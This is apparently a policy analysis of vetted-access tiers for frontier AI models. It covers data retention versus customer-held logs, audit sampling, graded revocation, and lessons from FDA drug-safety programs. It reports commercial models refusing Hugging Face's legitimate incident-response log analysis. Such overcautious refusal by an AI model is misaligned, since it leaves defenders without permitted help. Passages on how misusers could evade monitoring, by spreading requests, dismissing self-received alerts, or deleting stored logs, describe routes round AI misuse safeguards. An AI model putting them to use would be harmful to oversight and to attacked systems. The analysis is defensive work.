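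A calculation with invented figures shows why a customer's request history matters. Suppose 1 in 1,000 approved customers is an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as honest customers to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the customer is an attacker is about 0.3%. After eight, if each counts as independent evidence, the odds have risen by a factor of 3⁸, or 6,561, and the chance is about 87%. A system that deletes each request after checking it would calculate 0.3% each time and never raise an alarm.

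Real evidence is weaker than this because the requests aren't independent. An honest tester who asks how to bypass a login will probably ask about remote access next.

The monitoring system has to store some record of each customer's use, but it could keep a running score and delete the conversations. Anthropic already keeps safety classifier results for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose prompts and answers it otherwise doesn't store. But a score reflects only the patterns the developer knew about at the time. Once the conversations are deleted, the developer can't search them for newly discovered attack methods, and a reviewer can't read them to check a customer's claim that an alarm was false.

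Attackers can also spread out their requests. If the attacker in the example sends one suspicious request every ten days, a 30-day record contains about three of them, and the estimated chance reaches only 2.6%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days is the right number.

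### The dispute over data retention

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect with Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It affected businesses that had zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored other customers' conversations. By default, no employee can read the retained data. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations in certain cases, such as when Anthropic's automatic systems have flagged them, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

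OpenAI similarly keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default but lets approved business customers opt out. The two companies disagreed about whether customers should still be able to opt out on the most capable models.

Many regulated companies accepted Anthropic's security argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that storing data with another vendor required these companies to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also restricted who could see privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not have had clearance. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the retention requirement kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models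 and led Microsoft to restrict their use internally.

Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't follow. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, would look for patterns across a customer's conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores them encrypted, and the customer holds the keys. In both, automated systems scan the conversations and send the customer a full alert if they find a problem. OpenAI learns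 only the problem's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the whole market.

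Under EFS, the customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a Safety Case, which contains none of the conversation. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team then reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. For models sold through Amazon Bedrock and some sold through Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead.

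| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who gets the alert | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic | Approved reviewers |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Anthropic's EFS with its privacy options turned on | The customer | The customer | The customer |

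In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research observed that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to investigate the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He thought the design would work technically but that verification would be hard. Shortly afterwards, with EFS, Anthropic also moved the investigation to the customer.

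Having customers store their own conversations has a security advantage, particularly for vetted tiers. A penetration tester's conversations can contain working exploits for flaws that clients haven't fixed. If a developer stored such conversations from hundreds of testing firms in one place, a single break-in could expose all those clients.

### When the customer is the misuser

EFS works well against an outsider who steals a bank's API key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It also works against a dishonest employee if someone else reads the alerts. In a five-person testing firm, the employee who reads the alerts may be the one who triggered them. A developer should therefore require that at least two people receive each alert, including one who doesn't use the restricted model.

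If the whole company is a front for criminals, EFS sends the alert to the criminals. They can dismiss it as a false alarm, and they learn which behavior to avoid. They also control the stored data, so they might try to delete the evidence.

OpenAI receives a limited signal that lets it act against an account without the customer's cooperation, which is an advantage over sending alerts only to the customer. But a signal such as "exploit development, high severity" also describes an honest penetration tester's routine work. The signal would be more useful if customers registered the systems they had permission to test and the automatic monitor reported requests that fell outside that list. Even then, the monitor would miss attacks rehearsed on a private copy of the target.

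OpenAI has a second option called Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severely risky activity, it can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models. It may then store conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them, but it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. A criminal who gets this notice will probably stop or go elsewhere. That may prevent further harm, but OpenAI still cannot retrieve the earlier conversations.

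Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't directly address a customer that is itself the attacker, though it helps that classifiers still check each request and only eligible organizations can use EFS. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged conversations, even under ZDR, but its description of EFS says the company keeps no copies after the data moves to the customer's storage. Anthropic hasn't clearly explained how it reconciles these two statements.

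Anthropic could close part of this gap without abandoning customer storage. Customers choose each component of EFS separately, including review without Anthropic's staff. For Red Team Access and Specialized Access, Anthropic could let customers store their own logs but require them to allow human review of the most serious flags. Some banks would refuse, but they could still use the ordinary models with full privacy.

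### How far the rollout has got

EFS entered public beta on November 23 for eligible customers. Two days later, Pogorelec reported that it covered Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, but not yet Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September. By late November, its documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage, and referred to a technical white paper.

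Neither company appears to have published how much misuse its system catches or how often it raises false alarms. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

In the meantime, Anthropic exempted eligible organizations, letting them use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR from September 1 until EFS was ready. For almost 12 weeks before the beta, these customers were covered by neither the 30-day record that Anthropic had called essential in August nor the system meant to replace it.

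The exemption also applies to the vetted tiers. Anthropic generally requires data retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, but organizations exempt from retention on its Fable or Mythos models can use the program with zero data retention for internal work. These customers therefore get reduced blocking while Anthropic keeps no conversations to search for patterns. Many are probably large, well-run companies that pose little risk, but someone who stole an account at one of them could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

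Anthropic often doesn't need to exempt a whole organization, either, because a customer can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. A bank could accept retention for its security testers while keeping ZDR for its lawyers' conversations. The vetted tier already needs its own workspace in Anthropic's developer console, so this would take little extra work. Anthropic could require retention in that workspace until the customer has moved to EFS.

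### Rechecking eligibility

Customers change after approval, in ways their prompts may not reveal. A testing firm, for example, may lose its accreditation, get a new owner or start working for a foreign government. Its certified testers may leave, and the firm may forget to close their accounts.

A developer can automate most rechecks. It can compare customers with sanctions lists every week and look up company registrations and certificates before they expire. Every three months, an administrator should confirm that each user still works for the customer and still needs access. With only an annual form, a tester who left in January could keep an account until December.

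The developer should review a customer again immediately after changes such as a sale of the company, a move to another country or a new kind of client. The contract should require customers to report these changes within a few days. The developer can also watch for signs of unreported changes, such as a new email domain or a new name on a customer's invoices.

Anthropic reserves the right to review program access at any time but doesn't appear to publish a review schedule. Rechecking is more useful when the developer looks for new information instead of asking the customer to sign the same statement again.

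### What an auditor should check

To audit a five-person testing firm with Red Team Access, an auditor might pick ten sessions in which the model wrote an exploit and ask which client each one was for. The firm would supply each contract and the system owner's written permission, with prices and findings blacked out. The auditor would check that the dates and internet addresses match the session, then call two of the clients on phone numbers it found independently.

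The auditor also tests the firm's controls. To check that the firm restricts outgoing traffic, the auditor tries a harmless connection that should be blocked, rather than relying on the firm's word. The firm provides its current login settings and a list of employees who recently left, and the auditor looks for accounts that should have been removed. The auditor needs proof that background checks took place but does not need to read employees' personal details.

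If the firm stores its own logs, it could hide the incriminating ones. To detect missing logs, the auditor can compare the number of requests in the logs with the number on the developer's bills. OpenAI treats billing and usage statistics as separate from customers' content, so it can keep these numbers under zero data retention (ZDR). The developer could also store a digital fingerprint of each conversation, which would expose later changes without revealing the text.

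These checks measure what customers do. The fentanyl program relied too much on surveys of what doctors knew, and an online quiz about Anthropic's usage policy would repeat that mistake. Better measures include the share of sampled exploits that had valid permission, the share of user accounts belonging to people who had left the customer's organization, and the time between an alert and a human review.

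The developer should test its monitoring too. It could hire testers to pose as dishonest approved customers and attack only systems built for the purpose. If the monitor caught 12 of 20 planted cases, the developer would know that the monitor had missed 40% of them. Audits of real customers can't provide this rate, because nobody knows how much misuse the audits failed to find.

### How many customers to audit

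Suppose a share p of customers break the rules and an auditor picks n customers at random. The chance of finding at least one rule-breaker is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of approved customers break the rules, auditing 149 customers at random gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹) of including at least one violator. The number of audits needed for the same chance rises quickly as violations become rarer.

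| Customers who break the rules | Random audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that an audit always detects a violation. If audits detect only half of violations, a 2% violation rate requires 299 audits. The formula also assumes a large program. If a program has 500 customers and 10 of them break the rules, 129 audits would be enough, because each audit covers a larger share of the customers.

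If 149 audits found no violators, the developer could be fairly confident that under 2% of customers were breaking the rules in ways an audit can detect. If they found three violators, the best estimate would be 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.8%. The developer would need more audits to tell whether the rate had fallen since the previous year.

Random audits work well for measuring common failings, such as old accounts and missing permissions, but poorly for finding a few malicious customers. Under the break-even rule, a dangerous tier might be acceptable only if no more than 1 customer in 10,000 misuses it. At that rate, finding one such customer would take more random audits than most programs have customers.

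The developer should audit customers who seem risky as well as a random sample. Suppose 100 of 5,000 customers break the rules, and 250 customers, including 40 of the violators, show warning signs such as unusual activity, a recent change of owner or late paperwork. On average, 100 random audits would find 2 violators, while 100 audits within the risky group would find 16. But the developer shouldn't combine the two results into one violation rate, since the risky group isn't typical of all customers.

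Each tier needs its own random sample. A developer could audit 149 customers a year in each of the lower tiers and, if the top tier is small enough, every customer in it. If an audit cost $3,000, an illustrative figure, 149 audits would cost $447,000, or about $90 for each customer in a tier of 5,000. Small firms may struggle to spare staff for an audit, so the auditor should do most of the work remotely and tell them in advance which records to keep.

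### Who audits and what to publish

As with approvals, the sales department should have no say in audits. The customer shouldn't choose or pay the auditor either, because it may look for a lenient one. The developer could pay auditors a fixed fee from its safety budget, assign them at random and change them every few years. The fee shouldn't depend on what the audit finds, and the auditor should report to the board or an outside body.

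The outside auditor also needs to examine the developer. The fentanyl manufacturers largely assessed their own program, and an AI company can likewise overlook its own mistakes. The auditor should check whether reviewers followed up on serious alerts, whether rechecks took place on time, and whether the developer treated large customers more leniently.

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published audit results for approved customers in its cybersecurity or biology tiers. The companies may audit these customers privately, but outsiders can't tell how many have the controls they attested to, or how many used a model with reduced safeguards on a system without its owner's permission.

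A useful annual report would give the number of customers in each tier, how many the auditor checked, how the auditor chose them and what share failed each check. It would report random and risk-based samples separately, with margins of error, and include the results of the planted misuse tests. It should also state how many customers use zero data retention (ZDR) or store their own logs, because the developer knows less about what these customers do. Customer names and detailed detection methods can stay private.

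## Suspending, revoking and restoring access

A developer needs a range of responses to rule violations, because an attack on a hospital justifies closing an account and an expired certificate does not. It also needs to use those responses. The fentanyl program had a written scale of penalties, yet it never removed a doctor for prescribing to patients without opioid tolerance.

### A graded scheme

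The standards and deadlines in this table are suggestions, since AI developers have published little about which responses work.

| Step | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Late paperwork, or one request outside the approved work | A record of the lapse or request | Automatic system for paperwork, a reviewer for requests | Within a day, with a week to respond |
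| Return to default safeguards | Signs of a stolen login, repeated requests outside the approved work, or an ignored warning | Reasonable suspicion | Automatic system; a reviewer checks within hours | Minutes |
| Suspension of the account during an inquiry | Signs of an attack that default safeguards may not stop | Specific evidence, such as a live target outside the customer's contracts | Senior reviewer on call | Within an hour; expires after seven days unless renewed |
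| Removal of one user | Misuse or login sharing by one person | Session records and the user's reply | A reviewer who did not order the suspension | Within a week |
| Removal of the organization | False attestations, or managers who knew of misuse and ignored it | Audit findings and the organization's reply | A panel independent of sales | Within 30 days, on default safeguards meanwhile |
| Account closure | Deliberate, serious misuse, or a front company | Strong evidence of intent | The same panel, with a lawyer | Same day if harm is likely to continue |
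| Report to authorities | A serious crime or a danger to people | Preserved records that support the suspicion | Heads of safety and legal | Immediately if the danger is urgent |

A developer can skip steps. For example, if it catches a customer running a ransomware operation, it should close the account without warning, and it may need to call the police before finishing its own inquiry.

Blocked requests are weak evidence for decisions to suspend, revoke or restore access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, and approved testers still run into blocks on permitted work.

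To remove a single user, a provider must know which user sent the requests. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach a code to each request that identifies the user without revealing a name. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business does this, OpenAI may cut off only the suspicious user, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may temporarily cut off the whole organization. A vetted tier should require these codes so that one dishonest tester doesn't cause a whole organization to lose access.

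### Why a return to default safeguards can be quick

A customer on default safeguards can still write ordinary software and run products built on the model. Closing the account stops both, and the developer can no longer see what the suspect does next.

Let q be the chance that a suspected customer is misusing access, L the loss to an honest customer who is cut off, and H the further harm that cutting off a misuser would prevent. Acting does more good than harm if

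q > L / (L + H)

Suppose, with invented figures, that H is $1 million. If two days on default safeguards would cost an honest testing firm $2,000, the developer should impose them once the chance of misuse passes about 1 in 500. If closing the account would cost the firm $50,000, the developer should close it only once the chance passes about 1 in 21.

The comparison slightly favors the milder step, because someone misusing their access can still get some help from a model with default safeguards. It also assumes a review within two days. At a threshold of 1 in 500, nearly everyone the developer interrupts may be honest, so a slow review would seriously disrupt defenders' work to stop very few attackers.

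### Losing access during an incident

Two days on default safeguards can cost far more than $2,000 if the customer is under attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July, after AI agents broke into the company's systems, its responders tried to use commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The requests included real attack commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked them. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work".

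The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. With it, they did in hours what would usually have taken days. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that responders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged". Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a reason to favor them. But Hugging Face added that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

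Hugging Face didn't report losing vetted access, but if a developer returned an approved defender to default safeguards during an incident, the defender would face the same blocks as Hugging Face. If that cost the defender $500,000, then under the formula, the chance of misuse would have to reach 1 in 3 before the developer acted. OpenAI's temporary limits on its cybersecurity models last seven days unless the customer gets them lifted sooner, while the intruders at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems in one weekend.

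Before cutting off a customer who has reported an incident, a reviewer should call the security contact on file. If doubts remain after the call, the developer could disable exploit writing but keep log and malware analysis available. Because an attacker can also claim an emergency, the claim should entitle the customer only to a quick call.

Customers also need a backup. Hugging Face recommends choosing a capable model before an incident and having it ready to run in-house. Small organizations that lack the hardware or staff for this could seek approval from a second AI developer, which would also have helped when the US government's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026.

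### OpenAI's rules

Individuals lose Daybreak approval if they turn off the required account security, no longer have a qualifying hardware key, or leave an eligible plan. They keep their accounts and chats. To regain access, they must fix the problem and apply again, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. After a security lapse, they must also repeat the identity check, which is sensible because an intruder may have changed the settings.

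A lapsed subscription is a weaker reason to make someone repeat verification. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes losing approval in July only because a paid plan had ended. The user bought a new plan but failed verification with the same identity documents. OpenAI had said in its notice to contact Support about errors, but Support replied that it couldn't override the result.

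OpenAI's own error caused similar trouble in August. On August 19, approved users began reporting on the forum that Daybreak Blue had vanished from their accounts, and several said they had received no notice. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI blamed a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users" and said it had emailed them a way to verify again. Some replied that the process didn't work, including one who was rejected three times and then couldn't start another attempt.

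Another user lost access after being approved for more than a month. According to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), Support confirmed that OpenAI's error was the cause but said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new rejection. People who got back in easily had little reason to post, so these complaints don't show how often reverification failed.

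It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the fault let in people who should have failed the check. If it did, restoring everyone automatically would have been a mistake. OpenAI could have given users of this lower tier two weeks to verify again before removing anyone, and let a human reviewer correct errors in the results.

OpenAI automatically checks for dangerous biology and chemistry requests from API customers generally, and its *Safety checks* describes how its response escalates. It may delay an answer to a suspicious user while it runs more checks. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. When OpenAI is highly confident that one person has broken the rules, it blocks that person's identifying code from its models, and it "cannot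 currently unblock" individual codes. A developer shouldn't use a penalty that it can't reverse after finding a mistake.

Ordinary account holders have a clearer way to appeal. When OpenAI suspends or closes an account for breaking its policies, the notice contains an appeal link, and closure notices give the reason. Someone accused of misconduct can therefore get a review more easily than a Daybreak user who failed verification after a mistake by OpenAI.

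### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's program gives the company more discretion, and its rules include less detail about procedure. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic email from September that a customer published, predates the three tiers. It limited the approval to the uses described in the application, and Anthropic reserved the right to revoke or narrow the approval if the customer's activity went beyond them. Under the current rules, Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

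Narrowing a customer's access is a useful option, since a firm that misuses exploit writing may still need help with malware. Anthropic's program rules don't guarantee removed customers notice, reasons or an appeal. It is also unclear whether they can reapply after seven days, as rejected applicants can.

For ordinary accounts, Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form and members of an organization on hold request a review, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The Safeguards team both enforces the usage policy and handles these reviews.

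According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. Reviewing bans can therefore uncover thousands of mistakes, but these figures cover all accounts, so they don't measure how often Anthropic wrongly removes vetted customers.

### Revocations for misuse

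As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly reported removing a vetted customer for misuse. In the closest case, biology researchers hid their location and the purpose of their work from Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one researcher used US-based servers to reach Claude from an unsupported region. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Anthropic cut off the researchers' access, but the article doesn't describe them as members of a vetted program.

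The companies may have removed vetted customers privately, they may have missed serious misuse, or there may have been none. Outsiders could tell these possibilities apart more easily if the companies published the number of warnings, suspensions and removals in each tier, the reasons for them, and how many were reversed.

### How the DEA revokes a registration

US doctors, pharmacies and wholesalers need a DEA registration to handle controlled drugs. Before revoking one, the agency has to serve an "order to show cause". Under the U.S. Code (2021), the order must explain the grounds and cite the laws the registrant allegedly broke. It must also allow at least 30 days before the registrant has to appear, and state that the registrant may submit a plan to correct the problem. A regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Order to show cause* also requires a summary of the facts.

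The registrant has 30 days to request a hearing. According to *Before You Surrender*, a guide by the law firm Frier Levitt, an administrative law judge hears the case and the DEA has to prove its case. The DEA (2022) adopted a rule that lets it hold registrants in default if they miss that deadline or don't take part, so they can't delay the process by staying silent.

The DEA can suspend a registration before any hearing, but only for "imminent danger to the public health or safety". FDA Law Blog's *What to Do When You Receive a DEA Order to Show Cause* explains that the agency serves the order to show cause with the suspension, so the registrant can contest the case but can't handle controlled substances in the meantime. The DEA can also limit a revocation to one drug, much as an AI developer could withdraw one tier.

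The procedure can be slow. The DEA suspended a California company's registration with immediate effect on November 17, 2023, and did not publish its final decision, *Prescript Pharmaceuticals; Decision and Order*, until 2025. A small testing firm could go out of business waiting that long for a decision.

An AI developer can separate the emergency decision from the final one, as the DEA does, but work much faster. It could notify the customer as soon as it restores default safeguards, give written reasons within two days and decide an appeal within a week. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal and have the power to reverse that decision. For the upper tiers, that person should work outside the company.

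If a customer successfully challenges a suspension, the developer should restore the earlier approval without requiring a new application and record the suspension as an error. Access lost through an expired certificate or a missed payment should normally return once the customer fixes the problem. If one employee misused the model, the organization should show what it has changed, such as who can use the tier and who reads the alerts, before the developer restores access.

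### Can reasons help misusers?

A detailed explanation of why a user lost access can teach an attacker how to avoid detection next time. For example, if a developer reveals that eight suspicious requests in 30 days trigger an alarm, the attacker can stay below that number.

A customer can answer an accusation of misuse without knowing how the developer detected the activity. The developer could write, "On November 3, one of your users requested an exploit for a server outside your registered contracts." An honest firm could then produce the missing contract. An attacker could learn from the notice that the developer compares targets with contracts, but the program's rules would probably have revealed that anyway.

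Keeping the reason for a suspension secret protects nothing when the cause is a lapsed plan or an expired certificate. Failed identity checks are harder to explain, because telling a forger which feature of a passport looked wrong would help with the next forgery. The developer can still say whether the problem was with the document, the account or the plan. If it has to withhold more, the person hearing the appeal should see all the evidence.

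### Telling other developers

Someone removed by one developer for misuse can apply to another the same day. Several people locked out of OpenAI's program wrote on its forum that they had switched to Anthropic's. Honest users who had been locked out by mistake could use the second program instead, but a shared blacklist could have kept them out of both.

Developers should share only confirmed, serious misuse, not lapsed plans or unproven suspicions, and only after the customer has had a chance to appeal. Each entry should state what happened, expire after a few years and be open to correction. In an emergency, developers could immediately share technical details, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, and withhold the customer's name until the case is decided.

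Privacy law would probably allow a narrow list. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies share personal data for a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, if the person's rights don't outweigh it. They generally have to inform the person and correct errors. Stricter limits apply to data about criminal offenses, so an entry accusing someone of hacking would need careful legal review. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but a false accusation could lead to a defamation suit.

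Under competition law, rival developers can often share security information, but agreeing to refuse the same customers could be an illegal boycott. The risk is higher if a listed firm sells security tools that compete with Claude Security or Daybreak. Each developer should therefore decide for itself whether to serve a listed customer, and the list should contain nothing about prices or spending.

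A public authority could keep the record instead. The DEA publishes decisions that name the registrant, so a drug wholesaler can read them without any agreement with its competitors. A similar record for AI access would first need a law that defines serious misuse and gives the accused a hearing.

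## Measuring what the gate costs and deciding when to remove it

A developer can revoke one customer's access to a tier, or it can drop the approval requirement and open an activity to every customer. It should drop the requirement once the work lost because of the gate outweighs the harm the gate prevents, but a developer's ordinary records don't show either amount.

### Counting both sides

A gate prevents the harm that misusers would do if the activity were open to everyone, minus the harm they do with other tools instead. The developer can't observe this directly. The costs are easier to list, and the table does so with invented figures. It assumes that 6,000 honest defenders would each gain $10,000 a year from a tier. The paperwork discourages 1,000 of them from applying. The developer rejects 250 by mistake and approves the other 4,750 after an average of two weeks.

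| Cost of the gate | Calculation | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who never apply | 1,000 × $10,000 | $10.0 million |
| Honest applicants rejected | 250 × $10,000 | $2.5 million |
| Waiting for approval | 4,750 × $10,000 × 14/365 | $1.8 million |
| Reviews, at $200 each | 5,000 × $200 | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $15.3 million |

The gate does the most harm to people who never apply, and they don't appear in any approval statistics. To find them, the developer could survey customers whose work its classifiers often block and ask why they haven't applied.

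If each misuser would cause $10 million of harm, this gate has to stop at least two a year to be worth its cost. If misusers could do most of that harm with a freely available model, so that stopping one prevents only $1 million of harm, the gate has to stop at least 16 a year.

### Four drug programs

#### Thalidomide

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, under a program that enrolled every prescriber, pharmacist and patient. Sexually active women who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control and have a negative pregnancy test in the 24 hours before starting treatment.

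According to *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006), about 124,000 patients had registered by the end of 2004, including about 6,000 women who could become pregnant. One woman was pregnant while taking the drug and had a miscarriage. Two others were already pregnant when they received it. Even if all three count as failures, the rate is 0.5 per 1,000 women.

The program may not deserve all the credit. More than 88% of thalidomide use from mid-2001 was for cancer, and seriously ill women are less likely to conceive. It is also unclear whether everyone followed the rules. In US insurance claims, only 12% of women who could become pregnant had a record of two pregnancy tests before starting thalidomide or the related drugs lenalidomide and pomalidomide, although claims can miss tests.

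The program also produced many false alarms. Of 72 women with positive pregnancy tests, 69 weren't pregnant. If misuse is as rare among approved AI customers as pregnancy was among women in the program, most alarms about those customers will probably be false too.

#### Sodium oxybate

Sodium oxybate, a narcolepsy drug sold as Xyrem, is a form of GHB, which some people take recreationally and others use to drug victims. In the United States, a single pharmacy dispensed Xyrem, so it could spot a patient who was getting prescriptions from two doctors.

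*Safety overview of postmarketing and clinical experience of sodium oxybate (Xyrem)* (Wang, Swick and colleagues, 2009) reviewed reports from 15 countries between 2002 and March 2008, by which time about 26,000 patients had received the drug. Five reports of diversion were found among roughly 600,000 bottles, or 1 for every 120,000. The review also found ten cases of abuse and two confirmed sexual assaults involving the drug.

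These counts include only what somebody noticed and reported. People who want GHB can also buy it illegally, so they have less reason to seek out the prescription version, oxybate. RADARS System, which tracks drug misuse, found no reports of diversion and one street sale of prescription oxybate in US poison-center data from 2018 to 2023, but noted that people also misuse illicit forms.

An AI developer already resembles a central pharmacy, because every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. If little access is diverted from a vetted tier, the controls may be working, or attackers may be using something else.

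#### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin, once sold as Accutane, treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Since 2006, a program called iPLEDGE has required women who could become pregnant to take a pregnancy test each month and attest that they are using two forms of birth control or abstaining from sex. The doctor enters the test result, and the pharmacist needs the program's authorization to dispense the drug.

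Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening* (2019) reports that recorded pregnancies peaked at 768 in 2006 and ran at 218 to 310 a year after 2011. Other causes, such as falling teen pregnancy and wider use of long-term birth control, may explain some of the decline. The pregnancy rate was no lower than the 0.29% estimated for the previous, less demanding program, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

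Canada offers a rough comparison because its pregnancy prevention program was voluntary, as *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* explains. Researchers there found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* gives similar ranges for the United States (3.3 to 6.5) and Germany (3.5 to 6.7), but a much lower one for France (0.32 to 0.95). The US figures count only pregnancies reported to the FDA, while the Canadian ones come from administrative health data, so the comparison probably makes iPLEDGE look more effective than it was. Even so, it gives little sign that monthly authorization prevented more pregnancies than Canada's voluntary rules.

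The program's burden on patients is easier to see. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* found that the program's logistics were the most commonly cited cause of delayed and interrupted treatment, and that non-white patients interrupted treatment more often than white patients.

On December 13, 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new platform run by a different vendor. The Hospitalist (2022) reports that the website crashed repeatedly and callers waited for hours. Some patients had met every requirement but missed their deadline because they couldn't confirm a negative test on the site. On January 14, the FDA announced that, according to the manufacturers, most users should have access again (MDedge, *FDA updates status of iPLEDGE access problems*). Dermatologists said many patients had gone the whole month without the drug. Two-thirds of respondents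 to a Dermatology Times poll were locked out, though people with problems were probably more likely to answer.

A similar failure occurred in August 2026, when a technical fault at OpenAI removed some approved users from Daybreak Blue. A developer that changes its verification system should keep the old approvals valid until the new system works.

#### Clozapine

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. It can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so pharmacies could dispense it only to patients whose blood counts had been reported to a central program. In November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the requirement. According to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*, the advisers heard testimony that delays had led to hospitalizations and, in some cases, suicide attempts.

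When the program ended on June 13, 2025, the FDA removed the requirement to prove before each sale that the patient's blood had been tested. The FDA (2025) still recommends the same tests, and the label still carries the agency's strongest warning. The FDA concluded that the label was enough because doctors understood the danger much better than when the drug was approved in 1989, and because of studies covering 20 years of data.

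Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, examined the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New clozapine prescriptions averaged 9.86 per 10,000 person-months before the FDA stopped enforcing the REMS program in early 2025 and 14.99 afterward. The rate had climbed to 26.45 by April 2026, without a sudden jump.

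That increase is weaker evidence than it looks. The average number of patients starting clozapine each month fell from 154 to 140, while the number of patients in the data who could have started it fell faster. The share of patients taking clozapine rose only from 6% to 7%, so the program can't have been the only obstacle. Preusch and colleagues measured prescriptions, not infections or deaths, so their study can't show whether ending the program was safe.

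### Restricted drugs and generic competitors

A gate can also protect the company that runs it from competition. To get a generic drug approved, its maker usually has to test it against the brand-name version. This generally takes 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand drug, according to *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts*. Generic companies complained that brand companies refused to sell them samples, sometimes citing a REMS.

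The FDA had received more than 150 requests for help. Many involved drugs whose distribution the FDA didn't restrict, which led Gottlieb to suspect that brand companies were limiting sales to block competitors. For restricted drugs, the agency offered to check the generic company's safety plan. It had sent 21 letters telling brand companies that the safety program didn't prevent a sale.

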